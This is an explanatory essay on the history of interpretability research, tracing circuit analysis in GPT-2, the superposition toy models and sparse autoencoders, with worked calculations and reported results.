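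The simpler claim, that induction heads exist and work as described, held up well. Adam Scherlis reported that Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, had reliably found them in its own two-layer models. His team replaced the heads' learned attention with idealised versions. A perfect "look one token back" rule recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered about 65%, rising to about 75% when it could match two preceding tokens. Even in a toy model, the description left out roughly a quarter of the induction head's contribution. Tom Lieberum, a master's student in Amsterdam, found likely induction heads in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

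### Who gets the drink

The next step was a complete circuit for a natural task in an unsimplified model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and compared the logits of the two names. The correct name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time. *Interpretability in the Wild* made this task a standard test case. A later study, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), still uses it but reports an accuracy of about 80%, probably because it counts any other word as an error, not only the wrong name.

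They mainly used a refinement of activation patching, taking the replacement activations from a run on the same sentence with three unrelated names. This swap keeps the grammar but removes the information needed for the task. If patching a head lowers the logit difference, the head was carrying some of that information.

Plain patching can't distinguish a head that affects the output directly from one that works through other heads, because every later component receives the altered activation. Path patching alters only what a chosen set of later components receives from the head, along routes that pass through no other attention head. Wang and colleagues used it to work backwards from the output:

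1. They patched each head's direct path to the logits. Three heads, which they called name movers, pushed strongly towards "Mary". Two others pushed against it.
2. The name movers had to know which name to attend to, so the team patched the paths into their queries. Four heads mattered. Without them the name movers attended more to the first "John", hence the name S-inhibition heads (S for subject).
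3. Patching the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values led to heads active at the second "John". Some attend to the first "John" and detect the repetition. Others are induction heads, which attend to the token just after the first "John".
4. The induction heads in turn rely on previous-token heads, as in the two-layer models.

The circuit first detects that "John" occurs twice, then steers attention away from "John" and copies the remaining name. The team checked several of the parts separately. For example, when they passed names through the OV circuit of a name mover head, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

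The S-inhibition heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John", with the name itself as a weaker signal. Changing the position information coming from the earlier heads lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping its position lowered it by less than 8% as much as that patching did. In this task, the induction heads therefore signal a position instead of predicting the next word, so knowing what a head does on random tokens isn't enough to know its role in a particular task.

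The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The team found eight of them by accident when it knocked out all the name movers to check that it had missed none. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because these eight backup heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues suspect that this comes from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network and so encourages redundancy. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both Anthropic papers, introduced a video walkthrough of the study by calling the circuit "maybe the third example" of a well-understood circuit in a real model.

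### Testing a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit, including faithfulness. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the whole model M, and F(C) the average when everything outside the circuit C is knocked out. Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. They measured a gap of 0.46, which is 13% of F(M) = 3.56, so the circuit alone achieves 87% of the model's performance.

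Backup heads show why faithfulness isn't sufficient. If a model has two separate mechanisms for the same job, a circuit containing only one of them can be perfectly faithful. Completeness therefore requires that removing any set K of the circuit's heads affect the circuit and the model similarly, so that |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small. There are too many sets to test them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small differences, but a search that added heads to K one at a time to maximize the difference reached 3.09, almost as large as the whole effect under study, so the circuit fails completeness in the worst case. It passes minimality, which requires each head to matter in at least some setting, although some heads contribute only about 1%.

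The same paper gives another reason to doubt the faithfulness score. A cruder circuit, without the backup heads and the two heads that push against the right answer, came within 0.1 of the full model, so it scored as more faithful than the careful circuit. Only the completeness tests on random sets and whole classes of heads showed that it was worse.

If the model solves the task by detecting repeated names, as the circuit suggests, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra mention was of "John" instead. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

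These scores depend on how heads are knocked out. Setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on its average output. The team instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, computed separately for each template. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, which is half of the solution. With the three-name average, the rest of the model still supplies the grammar and the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose which name. The 87% therefore measures a narrower skill than completing the sentence from scratch.

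Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that seemingly minor changes in the ablation method strongly affect faithfulness scores. They concluded that published scores reflect the researchers' choices as well as the circuit. A faithfulness percentage is useful for comparing circuits under one fixed procedure, but of very little use for comparing results from papers that used different procedures.

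### Automating the search

Tracing the circuit by hand took many experiments, and researchers had to choose and interpret each one. In 2023, Wang's co-author Arthur Conmy and other researchers published a program called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). Researchers give the program a task, a measure of the output and pairs of inputs like those above. It starts with every connection between components in place and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it substitutes the activation from the altered input. If the output changes by less than a set threshold, it permanently removes the connection. In a test on GPT-2 small, with a task about which years can follow a given year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

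The program makes finding the connections less work, but people still have to work out what each head does. Its result also varies with the threshold and has the same problems as ablation.

Exact patching also takes a lot of compute, because it needs a separate run of the model for every component tested. Attribution patching is an approximation that takes less. It multiplies the difference between a component's two activations by the gradient of the output measure, so two forward passes and one backward pass cover every component. The approximation isn't always accurate. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared it with exact patching in two models that control robots and found that it tracked the exact results closely in only one.

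### Mostly a missing idea

The framework paper could have come earlier. Transformers date from 2017, GPT-2 from 2019, and a two-layer model without MLP layers takes little compute to train. Anthropic says in *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) that the paper "required relatively little engineering". The mathematics was not new either, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. Other researchers had already derived the same expansion into paths while studying what attention networks can express. Many had also looked at attention patterns, mostly to describe them or relate them to grammar. It seems that nobody had decided to use the algebra to read a model's weights from end to end.

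That remark comes from a post recruiting engineers, and recruiting was a reason to stress how much harder the later work was. The 2021 paper describes Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool for inspecting models of any size, as crucial, and says that experiments on large models informed the framework. The idea may have come more easily to people who could look inside large models every day. But other groups didn't need such a tool to confirm the result once they knew what to look for, so insight is the best candidate for what had held the work back.

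The induction-head study drew all its strong evidence from small models that many university groups could have worked with. Its comparison across sizes, however, required a series of models up to 13 billion parameters, trained on similar data, with snapshots from early in training. Few people outside the companies that trained such models had access to a series like this. Lack of access therefore limited work on the claim about large models, and the ablations that might have settled it required too much compute.

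The model used in the indirect-object circuit study had been public for three years. Bau Lab's course notes, *Circuit Discovery*, describe earlier work as probing or patching individual parts of a model, and date the first studies of entire circuits to 2022. The notes list Kevin Wang, the first author, as a Harvard freshman, which suggests that the work did not require long experience in the field. The study appeared less than a year after the framework paper and used that paper's account of heads throughout. Even with the framework available, researchers were short of time. Wang and colleagues say they skipped some checks on the induction and duplicate-token heads "due to time constraints". ACDC followed within a year of the study.

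### The layers nobody could expand

All three studies were about attention heads. The expansion into paths works because a head is linear once its attention proportions are fixed. An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, so the expansion can't continue through it, and researchers have to find out what the neurons respond to, as they did with InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues saw good theoretical reasons to be optimistic about this, but in practice they could seldom even form a hypothesis about what a neuron did. The exceptions were some neurons about 5% of the way through the model that respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. They suspected that superposition was the cause of the difficulty. By February 2023 another group had published evidence that typical neurons in language models are polysemantic, and Olah wrote that his team was relieved not to be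 the only one to find this.

Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers intact in all their main experiments. In a side test, the model still did well when they knocked out any single MLP layer except the first, but it could no longer do the task when they knocked out all the later ones together. The most thoroughly described circuit of 2022 therefore depended on computation that nobody had described. The team also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, a problem researchers took up again in 2025. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next model up, they found that some of the heads writing to the output did not attend to either name.

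## Superposition: from a conjecture to a tested model, 2020 to 2023

Elhage's team could seldom interpret MLP neurons, but a possible explanation had existed since 2020, when Olah's team saw InceptionV1 mix its car feature into dog neurons. Olah's team argued that later layers can still recover the dog feature accurately as long as cars and dogs don't appear together, so the network can represent an extra feature with little loss of accuracy. The superposition hypothesis is that networks do this routinely and so represent more features than they have neurons.

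This is plausible because, although a space with n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to each other, the number of directions that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.03, so reading the activations along one direction picks up only about 3% of what lies along the other.

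### Older roots

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to research on word embeddings, the vectors that language software uses to represent words. Sanjeev Arora and his co-authors had suggested that the vector of an ambiguous word is a sum of vectors for its separate meanings. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of "tie", whose main components lie close to words for clothing and words for competition records. Gabriel Goh, who later co-wrote *Zoom In*, explored the same idea in other kinds of embeddings.

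The mathematics is older still and comes from compressed sensing. Reconstructing a list of n numbers normally takes at least n measurements, but if at most k of the numbers are nonzero, roughly k log(n/k) suitable measurements are enough. The algorithms that do this search for a sparse list that fits the measurements, whereas a neural network layer only multiplies by a matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function. So it was unclear whether a layer could separate overlapping features, and whether ordinary training would find a suitable arrangement of them.

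### The toy model

In a real network nobody knows the true features, so nobody can count how many of them a layer holds. Elhage and colleagues got around this by inventing the features. Each input is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. Feature i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model has to squeeze the list into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then recover it:

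h = Wx  and  x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and b to minimise the squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ for each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Column Wᵢ of the matrix is the direction in which the model represents feature i. Feature j leaks into the output for feature i in proportion to Wᵢ · Wⱼ, an entry in the table WᵀW. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. A negative bias can push small leaks below zero, and the ReLU then sets them to zero.

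A model with two features and one dimension shows why the ReLU matters. If W = [1, −1], then h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). When only one feature is active, the model recovers it exactly, because the leak into the other output is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. When both are active with the same value, they cancel and both outputs are zero. Without the ReLU, the negative leak would count as an error every time, and a linear model never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) state this more generally in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. As two features that share a dimension become rarer, a ReLU decoder can recover nearly all of their variance, but every linear decoder leaves at least half of it unexplained.

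### What happens as features become rarer

With five features of varying importance and two dimensions, the trained model went through three arrangements:

- With no sparsity, it gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three.
- At 80% sparsity, it stored the four most important features as two opposite pairs and dropped the fifth.
- At 90% sparsity, it stored all five as a pentagon.

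Larger models behaved similarly. With 80 features and 20 dimensions, superposition began among the less important features and gradually reached the most important ones.

The switch from one arrangement to another can be abrupt. To isolate it, the team trained models with two features and one dimension, varying the sparsity and the importance I of the second feature while the first kept an importance of 1. If we leave out the biases, it is easy to calculate where the switch should happen. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. Dropping the second feature costs Ip/3, since the average square of a number between 0 and 1 is one third. Storing the two features as opposites costs something only when both are active, and comes to (1 + I)p²/6. Superposition is therefore the better of these two choices when

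p < 2I/(1 + I)

When the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the threshold is about 0.18. The two loss curves cross there, so the best weights jump directly from [1, 0] to [1, −1]. Elhage and colleagues call this jump a phase change, by analogy with water freezing. Their trained models showed boundaries similar to the calculated ones.

Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, again without biases, and found a solution that the team had missed. When both features are common and important, the model may give them nearly the same direction and confuse them. He also found that the best weights change smoothly in one part of the diagram. In a related model, researchers at Redwood Research showed that the shape of a feature's distribution matters as well as its rarity. Sharing a dimension helps for features of middling importance only if their kurtosis, a measure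 of how much of the variation comes from rare large values, is higher than a normal distribution's. Rare features often meet this condition.

### Five features in a pentagon

A regular pentagon shows how superposition fails when features occur together. Suppose the five directions have the same length r. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, with a cosine of 0.309, and the others are 144° apart, with a cosine of −0.809. We want a single feature with the value 1 to come out as 1 and its neighbours to come out as 0:

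r² + b = 1  and  0.309r² + b = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives r² = 1.447 and b = −0.447. The two more distant features receive a negative leak, which the ReLU removes, so the model recovers one fully active feature exactly. With several active features it does much worse:

| Features with the value 1 | Their outputs | Outputs for the other features |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0 |
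| Two neighbours | 1.447 each | 0 |
| Two that are 144° apart | 0 each | 0.447 for the feature between them, 0 for the rest |
| All five | 0 each | None left |

Neighbours reinforce each other, because each leaks 0.447 into the other, which offsets the bias. Two features 144° apart suppress each other, because 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 is below zero. Each also leaks 0.447 into the feature between them, and the bias cancels only one of the two leaks. The model therefore misses both features that are present and reports the absent one between them. Five of the ten possible pairs fail in this way.

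Sparsity makes such errors rare. If each feature is active 10% of the time, 59% of inputs contain no active feature, 33% contain exactly one and 8% contain two or more. If each is active half the time, 81% of inputs contain two or more, so the pentagon would be a poor arrangement.

The chosen bias distorts even a feature that is active alone. A value of 0.5 comes out as 0.28, and any value below 0.31 comes out as zero. The trained models used only a slight negative bias, probably because cancelling the leaks completely would have erased too many weak features.

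### Polygons and polyhedra

To see whether such shapes also occur in larger models, the team trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They then calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, each member of an opposite pair scores ½, and each corner of a pentagon scores ⅖. The scores could have fallen anywhere, but they clustered at a few fractions that correspond to tetrahedra (¾), triangles (⅔), opposite pairs, pentagons and square antiprisms (⅜). Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves as they repel each other. The features "repel" each other in a similar sense, because interference raises the loss.

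Elhage and colleagues thought this geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and might partly be a quirk of the toy model. Real features also differ in importance and tend to occur in groups, which distorts the shapes. When the team made one of the pentagon's five features rare enough, the model dropped it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs. The models placed features that often occur together at right angles where possible, and let features that never occur together interfere, as Olah's team had guessed about cars and dogs.

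### Computing with shared neurons

A layer computes with features as well as storing them, so the team also trained a network with a hidden layer of ReLU neurons to output the absolute value of every feature. The obvious solution uses two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The network had 100 features but only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features if no neurons were shared.

When features were active at least 30% of the time, each neuron represented a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons represented several, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic. At levels in between, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and several minor ones. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from its main feature and its weaker ones from a mixture, which matches what researchers had seen in language models.

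The team traced part of the mechanism in a smaller example. One neuron took in two features with weights of 2 and −½, and passed them on with weights of ½ and 2. Both features came out at the right strength, but the leak from the first into the second was 2 × 2 = 4, and the reverse leak was only ¼, so most of the interference fell on the second output. A second neuron inhibited that output whenever the first feature would have triggered it falsely, and the output ReLU removed the excess.

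Elhage and colleagues suggested from these results that a trained network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. They were more confident that superposition would occur in real networks than that the polygons would.

### Three possible remedies

If the hypothesis is right, examining neurons one by one will never give a complete list of what a network represents. Elhage and colleagues wanted such a list for safety reasons. Someone who can enumerate all of a model's features might be able to show that none of them takes part in a certain harmful behaviour, including behaviour that nobody thought to test for. They saw three routes to it:

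1. Build models without superposition.
2. Train a model normally and then find the directions of its features. This is dictionary learning, and it needs more directions than the layer has neurons.
3. Combine the two, by training models with less superposition so that the directions are easier to find.

The first route was easy in the toy models, where a penalty on the size of the hidden activations removed superposition but raised the loss. In a language model, removing superposition looked likely to raise the loss substantially, because many features are extremely rare and superposition lets the model represent them. For example, a model may be able to identify several of the team's own members, although their names probably make up far less than one in a million tokens.

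It might also have been possible to avoid superposition without making a model perform worse for the same amount of computation. A mixture-of-experts model runs only some blocks of its neurons on each token, so it can have many more neurons without more computation and has less need to share them among features. The phase change also offered some hope, since it implied that a model could be entirely free of superposition rather than just have less of it.

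Dictionary learning doesn't affect the model's performance, but it makes the analysis harder because researchers have to work out both the directions and how active each one is. A hybrid approach might get some of the benefit with little harm to performance. If training has settled on the best amount of superposition, reducing it slightly should hardly affect the loss.

### Why the first remedy failed

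Anthropic had already tried a mild version of the first route. In June 2022 it published SoLU, the softmax linear unit, which replaces the usual activation function in MLP layers with x · softmax(x). Strongly active neurons then suppress the others, which discourages the model from spreading a feature over many neurons. More neurons looked interpretable, but the researchers suspected that the change had made other features even harder to find.

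Later that year, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer found a way to train toy models whose neurons each had one meaning, in some limits with no apparent loss of performance. A year later, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), to which Jermyn was a main contributor, reported that several attempts to do this by forcing sparse activations during training had failed. The most extreme attempt allowed only one neuron to be active at a time (one-hot activations). Superposition can't occur under that constraint, since no feature can be a combination of neurons, but individual neurons remained polysemantic.

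A calculation with a single neuron shows why. Suppose each input contains exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next token. The neuron either fires or doesn't. The loss is cross-entropy, which is standard for language models and equals the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

- If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A with certainty a quarter of the time. Otherwise it has to spread its guess over three tokens. The loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82.
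- If the neuron fires for A and B, the model always has two tokens left to choose from. The loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The polysemantic neuron does better because a neuron that fires half the time gives the rest of the model more information than one that fires a quarter of the time. This argument applies only when there are fewer neurons than features, since the problem would vanish if each feature had its own neuron, but that shortage was already the reason for expecting superposition.

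The result depends on the loss function. With squared error, both versions of the neuron have a loss of exactly ½, so training does not favor the mixed one. Since language models train on cross-entropy, Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not make them fully monosemantic. Dictionary learning avoids this problem because it can use squared error to reconstruct the activations of a trained model.

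### Does it happen in real networks?

The one-hot models also weakened the original case for superposition, which had rested largely on polysemantic neurons. Such neurons are weak evidence for superposition if they can arise without it. Lecomte and co-authors showed in 2024 that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature. Random starting weights may place two features near the same neuron, and noise or a sparsity penalty during training can then keep them there. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes the outcome as a stable state that the model doesn't strictly need for good performance. Rotation is another possible cause, because features at right angles to each other will look mixed if they don't line up with the neurons. Some of the meanings that neurons appear to have may not be real either. In 2021, Bolukbasi and co-authors examined the inputs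 that most activate random directions in a language model and found coherent patterns about as often as for neurons.

According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much each of these causes contributes to the polysemantic neurons of a trained model. They would want to see a decoder recover more features from a layer than the layer has dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

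Some evidence from real models supports superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2023 study of the Pythia language models by Gurnee and co-authors, who found many polysemantic neurons but could recover some concepts cleanly from small groups of them. This suggests that the models spread concepts over several neurons, but it doesn't show whether they represent more concepts than they have dimensions.

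Another test concerns scaling, the regular fall in loss as models grow. In 2025, Liu and co-authors argued that with strong superposition the loss should fall in proportion to 1/m, where m is the model's width, because the average squared overlap between directions is itself about 1/m. A fit to public language models gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. But the researchers treated tokens as features and looked at the matrix that produces the final scores, so they didn't show that interference causes the fall in loss throughout the network.

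In theory, a layer can store a number of rare features that grows exponentially with its width, but computing new features is much more demanding. Adler and Shavit proved in 2024 that a network with m neurons, a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute at most about m²/log m simple "A and B" functions at once. The limit applies when the network must be able to compute any selection from a large family of these functions.

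Training does not always find such solutions. In 2025, Braun and co-authors trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. It did better than it would have by handling 50 features and ignoring the rest, apparently by computing in superposition. In 2026, Bhagat and co-authors found that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features slightly in the target output. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. Their curves came from single runs, but another 2026 study, by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, also found that a network trained without the mixing handled half the features and ignored the rest when the loss was squared error. When they raised the errors to the fourth power instead, which punishes large errors more heavily, the network shared neurons among features. Each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron handled ten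 to twelve features.

The toy models of 2022 remain good evidence that networks can store features in superposition. Training can also produce computation in superposition, as the absolute-value network showed, but whether it does depends more on the task and the loss function than those first results suggested.

### Thirty months for a very small experiment

The toy models appeared 30 months after *Zoom In*, and a lack of compute doesn't explain the delay. A model with 400 features and 30 dimensions has only 12,000 weights. Some of the pictures required 1,000 training runs each, but those networks had only five hidden neurons. Access to models wasn't a problem either, because the experiments used artificial data and no existing model. Researchers at Redwood, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced many of the results from an early draft with their own code, and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI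 did so "with very little fuss".

One explanation is that the people most likely to do the work were busy. Olah, who suggested the toy model, had helped found Anthropic in the meantime. Nelson Elhage, who ran the first experiments, was also the first author of the framework paper on transformers. The problem had also become more urgent, because language models had few clean neurons that researchers could study instead. The toy models came less than nine months after the framework paper reported this obstacle.

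This explains the timing within one team but not why nobody else ran the experiment. The hypothesis was public, and compressed sensing was a mature field. The 2026 edition of *Scaling Monosemanticity* says superposition is arguably "just taking these ideas seriously" in neural networks, meaning the ideas from compressed sensing and related mathematics. *Zoom In* even named two of the later remedies, but it didn't offer a set-up in which the features are known and the experimenter can vary how rare they are. Researchers working on the closest problem, getting networks to separate the factors behind their data, often assumed a small number of important factors, while superposition needs a large number of rare ones.

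The lack of a clear formulation therefore probably held up progress most, followed closely by the limited time of a few people. The two are hard to separate completely, because outsiders may have had the necessary knowledge and simply not cared about polysemantic neurons. Others quickly built on the formulation. Redwood published its analysis the same year, and a group at the start-up Conjecture began trying to recover the features of a similar toy dataset with a sparse autoencoder. After *Towards Monosemanticity* came out in October 2023, Olah called superposition "primarily an engineering problem", as quoted in *What are polysemantic neurons*. He still expected it to be hard, but saw less risk that the whole approach would prove impossible.

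## Sparse autoencoders on small language models, 2021 to 2023

Dictionary learning is much older than the superposition hypothesis. In 1996 and 1997, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field published work on sparse coding and asked whether the visual cortex uses it. Sparse coding describes each image as a sum of a few entries from an overcomplete set, which has more entries than the data has dimensions. Other researchers later applied similar methods to word embeddings, and Subramanian and co-authors did so with a sparse autoencoder. By March 2021, eighteen months before the toy models appeared, a group that included Olshausen had applied dictionary learning to the inside of a transformer.

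### A dictionary for BERT

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun, Chen and colleagues studied BERT, a public language model with 12 layers. They assumed that each vector x in its residual stream is roughly a sparse sum of dictionary entries, x ≈ Φα. The columns of Φ are the entries, and the coefficients in α are never negative and mostly zero. Because every layer adds to the same stream, they learned a single dictionary for all the layers.

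Each round of training began with an iterative search of up to 1,000 steps, which found the coefficients for a batch of 200 vectors while the dictionary stayed fixed. Training then adjusted the dictionary slightly to reduce the error, keeping those coefficients fixed. About 200,000 rounds took two days on one Nvidia 1080 Ti, a gaming graphics card.

One entry responded to "left" as a form of the verb "leave", and hardly at all to the direction. A simple classifier that used only this entry's activation in layer 4 separated the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT fine-tuned to tag parts of speech. Another entry responded to unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)", which accounted for none of its 200 strongest activations in layer 6 but 95.5% of those in layer 10. A third responded to repeated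 passages whatever the words were, a finding that came nine months before Elhage and colleagues described induction heads.

Yun and colleagues also tested entries on sentences they wrote or altered. The activation of an entry for strings of adjectives fell from 9.5 to 5.3 when they masked most of the adjectives, and was zero on an unrelated sentence. These tests show what activates an entry, but finding out whether BERT uses it would have required removing the entry and observing the output.

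### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The sparse autoencoders of 2022 and 2023 had one hidden layer, usually wider than the input. Let x now stand for a vector of activations from the language model under study. (In the toy models, x stood for the features themselves.) The version that Bricken and colleagues used computes

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)  and  x̂ = W_d f + b_d

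The first formula is the encoder, and each number in f is the activation of one learned feature. The second is the decoder, which rebuilds x from those features. Column i of W_d is the direction of feature i. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise, on average over many vectors,

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which increases with the total activation, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more directions than x has dimensions could reproduce x perfectly using meaningless directions.

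A small calculation shows why the penalty favours meaningful directions. Suppose x consists of one feature with the value 1. A dictionary that contains the feature's direction needs a single coefficient of 1. A dictionary that instead has two perpendicular directions, 45° to either side, needs two coefficients of 0.71, which add up to 1.41, so the penalty is lower for the first dictionary. A penalty on the squares of the coefficients would be the same for both, because the squares add up to 1 in each case. The columns of W_d must also keep a length of one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the columns.

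The penalty also makes feature values come out too low. If a feature's true value is v and nothing else is active, the loss for an estimate f is (v − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = v − λ/2, or at zero when v is below λ/2. This removes small values, which are often interference, but also lowers every larger value by λ/2.

The encoder has the same form as the second half of the toy model, whose output could be compared with the true features during training. A sparse autoencoder is trained on the mixed vector alone, so it has to rely on the assumption that the features are sparse.

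In practice, many hidden units die. A unit that outputs zero on every input receives no gradient, so ordinary training can't revive it. Bricken and colleagues resampled such units four times early in training, after 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 steps:

1. They found the units that had not fired in the last 12,500 steps.
2. They measured the loss on 819,200 vectors and drew one vector for each dead unit, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
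3. They scaled this vector to length one and made it the unit's new direction in the decoder.
4. They pointed the unit's encoder weights the same way, but at only a fifth of the average length for live units, and set its bias to zero.

New features start where the reconstruction is worst, and they fire weakly at first, so they hardly affect the rest of the dictionary.

### From toy data to real models

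The first results after the toy models came within three months. Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (December 2022), an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, began with artificial vectors made from twice as many known features as dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. An autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered the true directions almost completely, to the researchers' "slight surprise", because they had thought it might reconstruct the vectors well with the wrong features. The method worked across an almost tenfold range of λ, the weight of the penalty, and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary.

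The results on the MLP layers of a six-layer language model were unclear. The group had no known features to compare against, so they looked for indirect signs, such as whether dictionaries of different sizes contained similar features. On the toy data, this similarity peaked at the right size, but on the language model the dictionaries often differed and there was no clear peak. Sharkey later suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough. He also regretted dividing the penalty by the number of features, which made good settings harder to find. He regretted publishing a very tentative estimate of more than 100,000 features in such a small model as well, because many readers took it too seriously.

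Sharkey then supervised a larger study, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). The team trained autoencoders mainly on the residual streams of two public Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, using the same weights for encoding and decoding. They rated the resulting features with a method that OpenAI researchers had published earlier that year. GPT-4 generates a description of a feature from texts that activate it, and GPT-3.5 uses the description to predict the feature's activation on other texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

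The learned features scored far higher than single dimensions, random directions or the output of principal and independent component analysis, but these were weak baselines. The first five features in one dictionary, not selected for quality, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The advantage also shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last, perhaps because descriptions based on input texts suit early features better.

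Other tests did not depend on descriptions. Changing a few learned features shifted the model's answer as much as changing a larger number of principal components, on the sentences Wang and colleagues had used about who receives an object. Cunningham and colleagues also started from a feature that predicts closing brackets and traced its causes by ablating features in earlier layers, which produced a small tree of features. The dictionaries still lost a lot of information. When the team replaced the stream in one layer of the smaller model with its reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.) MLP layers also remained difficult because so many units died that there were sometimes fewer surviving features than neurons.

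### A one-layer model in detail

*Towards Monosemanticity* appeared three weeks later and focused on the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Bricken and colleagues called this model the simplest language model they profoundly didn't understand. Its features affect the output scores almost linearly, so they could read each feature's effect from the weights. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on about 8 billion activation vectors and closely studied one with 4,096 features.

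"Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) compared the activations of a few features with a simple formula that estimates whether a text belongs to a category. Text in Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated one feature. It made up 25% of the tokens that activated the feature most weakly and 98% of those that activated it strongly. The feature did not activate on some Arabic tokens, such as a common prefix meaning "the", but a second Arabic feature did.

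The autoencoder was trained only on activations, so the Arabic-script feature's effects on the model's output were an independent check. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. When the team fixed it at its highest observed value and had the model continue a list of numbers, the model produced Arabic script. The team could not have found the feature by looking at single neurons, because only one text in Arabic script appeared among the 20 strongest examples for each neuron, counted across all neurons. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a feature whose activations correlated with this one's at 0.91.

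Features for DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters) passed similar tests. Bricken and colleagues admit they picked these features because they are easy to check. The work on curve detectors in InceptionV1 had the same weakness, but Bricken's team also tried to rate typical features.

### Rating the other features

Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, scored 162 features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activation, not only the strongest. On a scale up to 14, the median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning he typically couldn't even guess what a neuron did. One rater from the team is weak evidence for a general claim, but the gap is very large.

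Claude, Anthropic's language model, also predicted activations from descriptions much better for features than for neurons. In another test, it judged whether a feature or neuron made a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

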